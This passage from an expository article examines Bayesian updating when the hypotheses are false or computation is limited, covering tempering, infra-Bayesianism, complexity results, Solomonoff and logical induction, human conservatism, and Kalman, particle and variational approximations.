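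Grünwald and van Ommen chose their data to expose this problem, and they say further study is needed to determine whether it arises in real data. Their evidence for regression comes from simulations, averaged over 30 runs. For classification, Grünwald and Langford had already proved that a Bayesian learner's error can stay above the lowest achievable level no matter how much data it sees, even if it has only countably many hypotheses.

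### Letting evidence count for less

Several methods can protect an agent against false hypotheses. The table shows how each would handle the fair coin if the agent started with only the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7.

| Method | Long-run probability of heads | Condition for good predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.4 | One hypothesis is true |
| Tempering | 0.4 | One hypothesis predicts well |
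| Moving only part of the way to the posterior | 0.5 | A weighted average of the hypotheses is true |
| Adding "the bias is unknown" as a hypothesis | 0.5 | The new hypothesis covers the truth |
| Allowing any probability from 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.7 | The truth lies in the range |

*Tempering* raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$:

$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \propto P(e \mid h)^{\eta}\, P(h).$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the agent learns nothing. Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\eta$ with the SafeBayes algorithm, which tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and scores how well a hypothesis drawn at random from the tempered posterior would predict the next observation. Because it scores hypotheses individually, bad hypotheses don't score better when their average resembles the noise. In a smaller demonstration with 100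 data points, it chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4.

In the main experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as ordinary Bayesian updating with a correct model. This is about the best possible, since half of the observations carried almost no information. When Grünwald and van Ommen instead chose $\eta$ by a standard Bayesian method, the problem remained, because that method scores the average of the hypotheses' predictions.

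Grünwald had earlier proved that a version of SafeBayes concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence, if the likelihood ratios are bounded and the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses near the best one. The algorithm must compute a posterior for every value of $\eta$ after every observation, and it usually does slightly worse than Bayes' rule when the model is correct. Tempering also departs from conditionalization, so the betting argument applies to it. In other cases, giving the evidence extra weight seems to help, as in the cold posterior effect found in neural networks.

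Tempering doesn't help with the coin, where even the best hypothesis is poor. With $\eta = 0.4$, the odds on 0.4 after 100 balanced tosses are 14 to 1, compared with 790 to 1 under Bayes' rule, but they reach 790 to 1 after 250 tosses. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024, revised October 2025) argues that tempering leads in general to the same final certainty as Bayes' rule.

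They study a different rule, in which the agent moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior:

$$\text{new belief} = (1-\gamma_n) \times \text{old belief} + \gamma_n \times \text{Bayesian posterior}.$$

The weight $\gamma_n$ shrinks as evidence accumulates, for example as $1/n$, but not so fast that learning stops. For a finite set of hypotheses and independent observations, Bervoets and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge on the weighted average of its hypotheses that is closest to the truth. For the coin, the agent eventually puts probability 2/3 on 0.4 and 1/3 on 0.7, so it predicts heads with probability 0.5. At this belief, a head would take the Bayesian posterior for 0.4 to 0.53 and a tail would take it to 0.80. These average to 0.67, so the belief does not change on average. The martingale property now holds under the true probabilities as well as the agent's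 own.

Under the partial rule, the agent still converges on a hypothesis if it is true, so a belief that stays divided between different hypotheses is evidence that all of them are false. But the agent may learn less about a hidden state. In one of the paper's examples, a signal appears with probability 2/3 in the true state and 1/3 in the other. If the agent thinks these probabilities are 1/10 and 9/10, Bayes' rule makes it certain of the wrong state, while the partial rule leaves it assigning probability 7/24 to the true one. If it thinks they are 9/10 and 1/10, Bayes' rule makes it certain of the true state, while the partial rule leaves it at 17/24. The partial rule thus keeps a badly wrong model from making the agent certain of the wrong state, but it also keeps the agent from becoming certain of the true state when the model is wrong only about the strength of the evidence.

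### Adding a hypothesis for everything else

An agent could keep Bayes' rule and reserve some prior probability for "none of the above". To update the probability of this catch-all hypothesis, the agent must specify how likely each observation is under it. Suppose the agent gives 1% to the hypothesis that the coin has an unknown probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and divides the rest equally between 0.4 and 0.7. If half of the tosses are heads, the catch-all has a probability of only 2% after 100 tosses, because it spreads its predictions over many values that turn out to be wrong. After 500 tosses, it has 97%, and the agent predicts almost as well as if it knew the coin's true bias.

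This works because the new hypothesis includes the truth. If the coin alternated between heads and tails, the agent would still give heads a probability of about 0.5 on each toss and miss the pattern. No formula can assign a likelihood to data under "something I have not thought of", so any catch-all hypothesis whose probability an agent can update is only a larger model with its own assumptions.

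The agent can also check its model without naming an alternative. If it is sure that the probability of heads is 0.4, it expects about 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, give or take 15, so 500 heads would be a strong sign that something is wrong. Bayes' rule alone doesn't detect this, because it only compares the hypotheses the agent already has. Someone must decide in advance when to run such a check and what the agent should do if the model fails it.

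### Sets of probabilities and infra-Bayesianism

An agent that isn't confident in any single probability distribution can use a set of them, an approach called imprecise probability. In a cautious version, the agent judges each action by its lowest expected reward over the set. If the true distribution is in the set, the action's real expected reward can't be below that minimum.

Whether a set of probabilities helps depends on what it covers. Suppose the agent keeps the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7 but, being unsure of its prior, allows any starting probability for 0.4 between 0.1 and 0.9. After 100 balanced tosses, those probabilities all lie between 0.989 and 0.9999, so the agent is again nearly certain of a false hypothesis. Doubt about the prior doesn't help when the likelihoods are wrong. If the agent instead allows the chance of heads on each toss to be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, the set includes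 the fair coin. The agent then turns down a bet on tails at 0.55, which an agent sure of 0.4 would accept at an average loss of 0.05. But if the real chance of heads were 0.6, the cautious agent would also refuse to pay 0.50 for a bet on heads, giving up an average profit of 0.10. More tosses wouldn't change this, because the agent's set doesn't specify how one toss bears on the next.

The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which combines such sets with learning. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* motivates it with two weaknesses of ordinary Bayesianism, which relies on realizability and has difficulty with environments that depend on the agent's own policy, such as those containing someone who predicts the agent. In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is itself a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world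 and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis can specify that every second coin toss lands heads without assigning probabilities to the other tosses. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must assign those probabilities too, and if they are bad enough, the agent may reject a real pattern.

The agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed reward, assuming the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave unspecified. For suitable classes of hypotheses, if the real environment fits one of them, the agent's long-run reward approaches at least what it could guarantee by knowing that hypothesis from the start. One of the hypotheses must still be true, but it can leave much of the environment unspecified. A hypothesis that specifies very little guarantees very little reward, and finding the best worst-case policy can take far more computation than an ordinary update.

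The update rule also changes. If the agent conditioned every distribution in the set on the evidence and then planned for the worst case, it could abandon a plan it had previously judged best, because the evidence may change which case is worst. To prevent this, the infra-Bayesian update keeps track of the reward that each distribution would have given in the cases the evidence has ruled out. The updated beliefs therefore depend on the agent's reward function.

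## Updating with limited computation

A larger set of hypotheses is more likely to contain a true one, but each update takes more computation. If the hidden state consists of $n$ yes-or-no facts, there are $2^n$ possible states, and a belief state assigns a probability to each. Twenty facts give about a million states, and three hundred give about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The prediction step of the Bayes filter takes even more computation, because the agent may have to consider a move from every state to every other. With twenty facts, this requires about a trillion multiplications per observation.

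An agent can store its beliefs compactly if each fact depends directly on only a few others. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of these dependencies, with a small table of probabilities for each fact. If each of 300 facts depends on at most three others, each table needs at most eight numbers, so 2,400 numbers are enough. The structure can also shorten the calculation. If the facts form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the agent can find the probability of the last fact by working along the chain, with four multiplications per link. Networks with more complicated dependencies may not allow such a shortcut.

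### What the hardness results cover

In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*. If an algorithm could always do it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, then every problem whose solutions can be checked that fast could also be solved that fast. Most computer scientists consider this impossible.

A logical formula with 20 yes-or-no variables can be turned into a network in which 20 fair coins set the variables and further nodes compute whether the formula is true. The probability that it is true is above zero only if some setting of the variables satisfies it. An agent that could always calculate this probability quickly could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied. As Suermondt and Cooper explain in *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (1991),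 the result concerns the worst case, for networks of any shape and with any facts as evidence. Some classes of network are much easier.

Approximating the answer runs into the same problem. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that unless every such puzzle has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a posterior probability to within any fixed error below 0.5. An agent can keep its error to at most 0.5 just by always answering 0.5. Kwisthout explains in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the result holds even if there is only one piece of evidence and no fact depends directly on more than three others.

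Even a rough answer can be hard to compute. Suppose the network has 40 more coins, and the agent learns that either the formula is true or all 40 extra coins landed heads. If no setting satisfies the formula, its posterior probability is 0. If at least one setting does, the formula's prior probability is at least $2^{-20}$, while the probability of 40 heads is $2^{-40}$, so the formula's posterior probability is above 0.999999. An answer with an error of 0.49 would therefore still reveal whether the formula can be satisfied.

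An agent can be good at simulating its world and still find it hard to update on surprising evidence. Without evidence, it can estimate the probability of a fact by simulating the network many times and counting the runs in which the fact holds. The number of runs it needs depends only on the accuracy required. To update on evidence this way, it must also discard every run that conflicts with what it observed. If the evidence had a prior probability of one in a million, only about one run in a million would be usable.

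### Planning is harder still

Choosing the best actions in a POMDP is harder still, even if the model lists every state explicitly. A single belief update then takes only about $S^2$ multiplications for $S$ states, but the best plan may have to account for every possible history. With two possible reports at each step, 30 steps can produce about a billion sequences of reports. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which makes a fast method even less likely than for an NP-hard puzzle. The problem can be solved quickly if the agent can see the state. They also found that even after unlimited preparation, an agent with limited time and memory at each step probably couldn't carry out the best policy.

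As with inference, this result is about the worst case. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) identifies a condition on the observations that makes nearly optimal planning easier. A POMDP is $\rho$-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least $\rho$ in every state. In the Tiger problem, guessing that the tiger is behind the reported door is right with probability 0.85 while the agent listens.

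If $\rho$ is 0.5, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is at most about one in a thousand. If the agent knew which guess was right, it could forget everything before it. Since it doesn't, it keeps its recent actions and observations and a probability distribution over how long ago the last correct guess was. The planning time then grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

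The condition is hard to meet when there are many states and few kinds of observation. Each observation can point to only one state, so $\rho$ can't exceed the number of possible observations divided by the number of states. A robot with 1,000 states and 10 possible sensor readings has a $\rho$ of at most 0.01. Since $1/\rho$ appears in the exponent of the planning time, the guarantee would be useless for this robot.

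### Approximation and restricted inputs

Cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian often answer the hardness results by assuming that the brain approximates. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij objected in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that this assumption isn't enough. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations, meaning the combination of true and false hypotheses with the highest posterior probability. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest, or even one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 1%.

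Kwisthout and colleagues agree that approximate algorithms often run quickly and work well, but attribute this to the cases on which people use them. An algorithm that works well on networks shaped roughly like trees may fail on others, so success on the easy networks isn't evidence that a theory meant to cover every network is tractable in general.

One recommendation is to specify which inputs the agent will face and prove that the task is tractable for those. For example, exact inference is fast if each fact has few possible values and the network has low *treewidth*, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, so the agent doesn't have to approximate. An engineer who builds a robot's world model can sometimes impose such a restriction, but the model may then leave out real dependencies, and the robot will again be updating its beliefs over false hypotheses.

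### A prior that no computer can evaluate

The most ambitious way to make sure a prior contains a true hypothesis is to include every hypothesis a computer could represent, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. His prior covers all programs that could generate the agent's observations and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs get more weight. If the shortest program for the true environment has 1,000 bits, the earlier bound limits the agent's total excess surprise to about 693 nats, however long it runs.

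No computer can calculate this prior exactly. The probability that the observations begin with a certain sequence is the sum of the weights of all programs that would produce that sequence. The agent can run the programs side by side and add each one's weight once it produces the sequence, so the estimate rises towards the true value. But Alan Turing's halting theorem implies that no general method can tell whether a program that has not yet produced the sequence ever will.

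Predictions are harder to approximate than the prior because a prediction is a ratio of two such sums. Suppose the programs that have succeeded so far give a weight of 0.02 to the next bit being 1 and 0.02 to it being 0. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 0.50. If another program finishes and adds 0.06 to the weight for 0, the estimate drops to 0.20, and a later program could raise it again. As *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains, the estimates eventually converge, but the next one isn't guaranteed to be closer than the last. The agent can never know how accurate its current estimate is. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), no procedure converges on one variant of the prior even in this weak sense.

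An approximate predictor can have a small average error and still do much worse than the ideal in a complex environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor that differs from the ideal by an amount $\eta$. Its extra prediction error is of order $\eta$ when averaged over environments according to the prior, but can be of order $\eta\, 2^{K}$ in a particular environment whose shortest program has $K$ bits. For $K = 30$, the factor $2^{K}$ is about a billion. The average stays small because such an environment has a prior weight of only $2^{-K}$, so even a large error there adds little to it.

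The choice of prior is also open to dispute. Its weights depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, has reservations about calling any such prior universal. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends Solomonoff induction as an idealization of learning with unlimited computation. It proves that a predictor can beat an idealized version of Solomonoff's only to the extent that the competing predictor's design already contains information about the data.

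### Uncertainty about what follows from the evidence

Even with a manageable set of hypotheses, Bayes' rule requires the likelihood $P(e \mid h)$, and working out what a hypothesis implies about the evidence can take a long time. Conditionalization assumes that the agent has already done this work. Suppose a physicist has known both a theory and a puzzling measurement for years, and then finds a proof that the theory predicts the measurement. She should become more confident in the theory, but conditionalization leaves her confidence unchanged because she has observed nothing new. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

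*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes *empirical* uncertainty, which an agent can reduce only by observing, from *logical* uncertainty, which it can reduce by thinking. An agent can't work out a computer's output by thought alone if the output depends on a hidden coin toss, but it can if the output depends on the 87,653rd digit of π. Under probability theory, however, the agent can't be unsure of that digit even before calculating it. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, and every statement implies a mathematical truth. So if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and the agent must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

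The betting argument leads to the same requirement. Suppose an agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each possibility a probability of 0.1. A bookmaker who has calculated that it isn't a 7 can sell the agent a bet on 7 for 0.10 and never have to pay. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, an agent can avoid all such losses only if it knows every logical fact that a bookmaker might know.

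Their *logical induction criterion* weakens this demand. It treats the agent's probability for a mathematical statement on a given day as the price at which the agent will buy or sell shares that pay 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proven statements. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A result is "possible" if basic logic and the published theorems don't rule it out. An agent meets the criterion if no trader whose strategy is computable in polynomial time exploits it.

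Each guarantee holds because a trader could make money if it failed. If a price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6, so every price must settle. If the agent kept pricing statements such as "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 0.20, a trader could sell a share in each and make about 0.10 per share on average. The prices must therefore approach 0.10, assuming no quick method predicts the digits better than chance. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. Provable statements get a price of 1, and statements that can be neither proven nor refuted stay strictly between 0 and 1. The agent also does at least as well in the limit as Solomonoff's prior, up to a constant factor.

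Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable agent can meet the criterion. Their algorithm goes through the possible traders one by one, gives each a budget, and combines them into a single trading firm in which later traders count for less. Each day the algorithm sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders must respond smoothly to small price changes. For example, if a statement is true exactly if its own price is below 0.50, a trader could profit at any price by buying below 0.50 and selling otherwise. But a trader whose orders change smoothly can't switch from buying to selling without a price at which it does neither.

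"Logical Induction" calls its result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computation and doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. Its guarantees also allow its beliefs to be arbitrarily bad for a long time. No computable formula can give, for each provable statement, a day by which its price will have reached 0.99, and likewise for every higher price. Such a formula would let us test whether any statement is provable, by searching for a proof while checking whether the statement's price had missed a deadline. No such test exists for any theory rich enough to describe computer programs.

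### Whether the ideal instructs bounded agents

Because no agent can carry out ideal updating, some researchers doubt that it is a useful guide for real agents. Richard Ngo makes this case in *Against strong bayesianism*, where he objects to the view that Bayesian reasoning defines an ideal by which we can understand all good reasoning. He has no objection to Bayesian statistics. He compares the ideal with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a gigantic table. If the table held the best action for every possible situation, Blockhead would behave like a superintelligence, but we would learn nothing about how to think by studying it. Similarly, an ideal Bayesian that considers every computable universe has to simulate each one up to the point where the evidence appears. Ngo considers this a different kind of activity from thinking, even if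 the two would give the same answers with infinite computation.

He adds that the ideal is bad advice if taken literally. An ideal Bayesian never reconsiders old evidence, takes every far-fetched hypothesis into account, and gains nothing by making predictions in advance. People should do the opposite in each case. A defender of the ideal can explain why, but only by appealing to common sense about limited reasoners, which isn't part of the ideal.

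One commenter replies with the example of the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency. Its equations alone won't improve a car, but an engineer who understands them may see where the car's engine wastes energy. Another commenter describes a company's spelling checker that multiplied a prior by a likelihood, each raised to a power fitted to data. The powers differed for no apparent reason, and the commenter investigated and found that some of the test data had also been used for training. After correcting this, the team used the same power for both, though not the power of 1 in Bayes' rule. This is a personal account of one program, but it illustrates how the Bayesian ideal can help locate a fault without determining the final design.

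Other alignment researchers accept that no agent could enumerate universes, but deny that a Bayesian agent would have to. They picture a world model made of small causal pieces that the agent reuses, as a programmer reuses functions. An observation changes the beliefs closest to it, and the changes spread only as far as they matter. Seeing a bird fly past the window has no bearing on the price of gasoline, so the agent doesn't need to recalculate that price. Similarly, to choose between two lunches, the agent needs only the difference in their expected value, so it can ignore everything the choice won't affect.

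An agent with limited computation would store results for later use, which explains some inconsistencies in its beliefs. Suppose it has stored a 90% probability that a bridge is open and an 85% probability of arriving on time. If it learns that the bridge is closed but doesn't revise the probability of arriving on time, its beliefs will conflict until it notices and recalculates.

This is a more plausible account of thinking than simulating every universe, and it answers Ngo's complaint about the internal process. But the hardness results still apply. Local updating gives correct answers quickly only in some networks, so the account depends on the world having the right kind of structure. Its supporters acknowledge that nobody yet knows what the updating algorithm should be for large, complex models.

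### People as bounded reasoners

People are the best-documented example of updating with limited computation, because psychologists have studied how they update for decades. In a task from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. As with the reports in the Tiger problem, only the difference between the two counts matters. There are four more red chips than blue, so the odds on the mostly red bag are $(0.7/0.3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, and the probability is 0.97. Edwards reported in 1968 that people typically estimated this probability at between 0.7 and 0.8, although 0.7 would be correct after a single red chip.

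Edwards called this *conservatism*. In other tasks, people err in the opposite direction, giving new evidence too much weight and neglecting the prior. A low answer also does not show that someone is breaking Bayes' rule. For a person who thought the bags were 55% and 45% red, the rule would give 0.69.

One family of explanations assumes that people consider a few possibilities drawn at random from the posterior instead of calculating it. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that this can be a sensible use of time. Suppose a person must bet on which of two bags is the right one, and the posterior probability of one bag is 0.97. Betting on a single sample wins 94% of the time, and following the majority of three samples wins almost 97%. If each sample takes one second and placing the bet takes ten, using one sample per bet yields about 8.6 wins per 100 seconds, while using three yields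 only 7.4. If placing the bet takes 100 seconds, using three samples is slightly better.

But taking only a few samples doesn't by itself explain conservatism. If people reported the fraction of their samples that favored the red bag, individual answers would vary widely, but their average would still be 0.97. An extra assumption can explain the conservatism. If a person initially considers every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely and treats two samples as evidence about it, the average answer falls to 0.73.

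Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a more general approach, *resource rationality*, in 2020. A resource-rational agent uses the procedure $m$, out of the set $M$ that its hardware can run, with the highest expected value after subtracting the cost of computation:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(m) - c(m)\,\big].$$

Here $u(m)$ is the value of the result the agent gets from procedure $m$, and $c(m)$ is the penalty for the computation it uses. A researcher specifies the task, the available procedures and their penalties, works out the best procedure, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the analysis. On this view, a person who starts from 0.5 and stops adjusting early may be reasoning well, if the benefit of further adjustment wouldn't justify the extra computation.

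In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that Bayesian modelers can fit almost any behavior because they can choose the prior, the likelihood and the rewards after seeing the data, and that simpler non-Bayesian accounts often fit equally well. Letting modelers also choose how heavily to penalize computation and which procedure the learner uses adds to this problem. For instance, at least three models give answers near 0.7 in Edwards's task.

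| Model of the person | 8 red, 4 blue | 16 red, 8 blue | 40 red, 20 blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule exactly | 0.97 | 0.999 | >0.999 |
| Gives evidence a quarter of its proper weight | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Thinks the bags are 55% and 45% red | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Uses two samples, as above (average answer) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues replied that particular models within a framework can be tested, though the framework itself cannot. They also denied that researchers who use Bayesian models must believe people are optimal. The table supports their point about testing, since with more chips the two-sample model stays at 0.75 while the others approach certainty. An experimenter could distinguish the remaining two conservative models by asking people how often the mostly red bag yields a red chip, since one model predicts they will say 70%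 and the other 55%. The reply is convincing only when researchers settle each model's assumptions before running the new test.

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, reports that Bayesian models now make quantitative predictions in almost every area of thought that psychologists study. This breadth is impressive if the same assumptions carry over from one area to another, but Bowers and Davis would also expect it from a framework that can fit anything. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, questions whether these models show that the mind approximates Bayesian inference. He considers three possible meanings of approximating one computation by carrying out another and finds problems with each.

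The sampling account also doesn't explain how a mind could draw samples with limited computation. If a mind could easily draw samples from any posterior, it could also easily estimate any probability closely by averaging enough of them, which Dagum and Luby's result makes very unlikely. Taking only a few samples doesn't make each one easier to draw. The account is therefore plausible only for problems whose structure makes sampling easy, and a modeler still has to show that people's everyday problems are of this kind.

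## Methods of approximation and the errors each one makes

Engineers reduce the computation needed for updating by restricting the form a belief can take, replacing the belief with samples, or training a network to produce it. Each method relies on an assumption and makes characteristic errors when that assumption fails. Some methods make beliefs too confident, while others lose alternatives that the evidence still supports.

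### Kalman filters

A *Kalman filter* stores a belief as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A belief about one quantity takes a mean and a variance, and a belief about 300 quantities takes 300 means and 45,150 variances and covariances, which a computer can easily update. The filter is exact if the prior is Gaussian, each new state is a linear function of the last one plus Gaussian noise, and each observation is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise.

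For one quantity with predicted mean $m$ and variance $P$, and a sensor with noise variance $R$, the correction for an observation $o$ is

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = m + K(o-m), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)P.$$

Suppose a robot's estimate of its position along a corridor has a mean of 10 m and a variance of 3. It drives forward 1 m, and wheel error adds a variance of 1, so the prediction is 11 m with a variance of 4. A sensor with a noise variance of 4 then reads 13 m. The gain $K$ is 0.5, so the new mean is 12 m and the new variance is 2. If the sensor had read 31 m, the mean would have moved to 21 m, but the variance would still be 2. This variance is correct if the noise is Gaussian. If the sensor sometimes fails, a reading that far from the prediction should raise the probability of a fault, but the filter cannot represent one.

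Most real motion is nonlinear, so the extended Kalman filter approximates each curve by its tangent at the current mean. If a robot drives 10 m with a heading uncertainty of 30° (one standard deviation), this approximation puts it exactly 10 m ahead, with no uncertainty in that direction. But any heading error shortens the forward distance, so the robot is actually 8.7 m ahead on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 m.

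Linearising can also stop a filter from learning from evidence. Suppose a sensor reports the square of a robot's distance from a beacon, but not which side the robot is on. If the robot's belief is centred on the beacon, the tangent to the squared-distance curve is flat there, so the reading doesn't shift the belief. A reading of 4 should split the belief into two peaks, near −2 and +2, which a single Gaussian can't represent.

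The same problem arises when a system switches between several linear modes. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, note that an exact belief about such a system is a mixture of Gaussians, and that the number of Gaussians usually grows exponentially over time. If a valve may open or close at each step, 20 steps can produce about a million Gaussians.

### Particle filters

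A *particle filter* represents a belief as a collection of particles, each a guess at the complete state. At each step, the filter moves every particle to a random next state drawn from the transition rule. It then weights each particle by the probability of the new observation in that state. Finally, it resamples, drawing a new collection in which particles with high weights tend to appear several times and others tend to vanish. Because particles can be anywhere in the state space, the method handles curved motion and beliefs with separate peaks. Its errors come from having too few particles where they matter.

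The *effective sample size* estimates how many equally weighted particles the collection is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is $1/0.9412$, or about 1.06 out of 4. If the filter resamples these particles, there is an 89% chance that all four new ones are copies of the first. The copies will spread out again if the motion is noisy. If the particles represent a fixed parameter, nothing separates them, and the filter is stuck with one value whatever it later observes.

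This collapse gets rapidly worse as the agent learns about more things at once. Suppose an agent faces many Tiger problems at once and hears one report from each, with the usual accuracy of 85%. Each particle assigns a side to every tiger. A report multiplies a particle's weight by 0.85 if it matches the particle's side for that tiger and by 0.15 if it doesn't, which cuts the expected effective sample size to about 67% of its previous value. With ten tigers, 1.9% remains, so an effective sample of 100 takes about 5,400 particles. With 50 tigers, it takes about 46 billion.

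In 2008, Chris Snyder and colleagues analysed this problem for weather forecasting and showed that the number of particles needed to avoid collapse grows exponentially with the variance of the log-likelihood across particles. This variance usually grows with the number of independent quantities the agent observes, so people often blame the number of dimensions. Because the tigers are independent, the agent could avoid collapse by running a separate filter for each one, and 50 probabilities would give the exact answer. Splitting the belief this way causes errors only when its parts are related.

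### Variational inference

*Variational inference* turns updating into a search for the best approximation within a simple family. Let $z$ be the hidden state, $o$ the observation and $q(z)$ any candidate belief. For every $z$, the definition of conditional probability gives $p(o) = p(o,z)/p(z \mid o)$. Taking logarithms, averaging over $q$, and adding and subtracting the average of $\log q(z)$ gives

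$$\log p(o) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(o,z)}{q(z)}\right]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid o)\big).$$

The left-hand side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the first term on the right lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The divergence can't be negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. The agent can estimate this bound without knowing the posterior, because it requires only the prior and the likelihood:

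$$\text{evidence lower bound} = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(o \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

For one report in the Tiger problem, the log-probability of the evidence is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. If the agent keeps its belief at 0.50, the lower bound on this log-probability is −1.03. The gap of 0.34 is the KL divergence from the agent's belief to the correct one. If the agent moves its belief to 0.85, the gap is zero and the update is exact.

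The errors come from restricting $q$. A common restriction, called *mean-field*, treats the hidden quantities as independent. Suppose a robot is unsure of both its own position and a wall's, each with a variance of 1, but a range sensor has measured roughly how far apart they are, so the two errors have a correlation of 0.9. The best factorised approximation gives each position a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, which is the variance the robot's position would have if the robot knew exactly where the wall was. A 95% interval computed from this variance would contain the true position only 61% of the time.

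The approximation is too narrow because variational inference minimises a KL divergence that is averaged over $q$. This heavily penalises giving probability to combinations that are almost impossible under the posterior, such as the robot being far to the east and the wall far to the west. A product of two wide distributions would include many of these combinations. Minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the posterior to $q$, keeps the correct variance for each position but discards the relation between them.

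| Variance of | Exact posterior | Mean-field variational | Product of exact marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each position | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Distance between robot and wall | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Sum of the two positions | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |

The direction of the divergence also explains why variational inference drops alternatives. Suppose the beacon leaves a posterior with two equal peaks at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single Gaussian that covers just one peak has a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both has a divergence of about 78 nats, because it puts most of its probability in the empty region between them. The method therefore fits one peak, and the result gives no indication that the other exists. If the peaks are unequal, the search may settle on the less likely one, depending on where it starts.

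A factorised belief can also make earlier mistakes permanent. The agent in the earlier example began as if it had already heard five correct reports and three wrong ones. If it now hears "left" twice, its exact belief is a mixture of two cases, with seven correct and three wrong if the tiger is on the left, and five of each if it is on the right. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) describes a common shortcut in which the agent instead raises each count by the probability that the report belongs there. This gives 6.47 correct and 3.53 wrong, for an expected accuracy of 0.647, close to the exact 0.643. But if the door then opens and the tiger is on the right, the exact agent lowers its estimate to 0.50, while the agent using the shortcut has already merged the two cases and can't separate them.

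*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) uses a less drastic restriction, the Bethe approximation, which keeps a joint belief for each group of directly related variables and requires overlapping groups to agree. This gives exact probabilities for each variable if the network of dependencies is a tree, but it can count the same evidence more than once if the network has loops.

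### Amortised inference

Variational inference normally runs a new search for every observation. *Amortised inference* instead trains a network on many cases to output an approximate posterior directly. Training takes a long time, but each later update requires only one pass through the network. The network uses the same weights for every case, so its approximation for any one case may be worse than the one a separate search would find. Researchers call this difference the amortisation gap.

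A very simple network shows how the gap arises. Suppose a hidden quantity has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the agent measures it with either a poor sensor (noise variance 1) or a good one (noise variance 1/9), equally often. The correct estimate is 0.5 times the reading for the poor sensor and 0.9 times the reading for the good one. If the network can only multiply every reading by the same number, the evidence lower bound is highest at 0.79, which gives too much weight to the poor sensor and too little to the good one. A larger network that also received the sensor's identity could learn both rules, but it would still have to compromise wherever it lacked the capacity to fit every case. Training also doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for observations unlike those in the training data.

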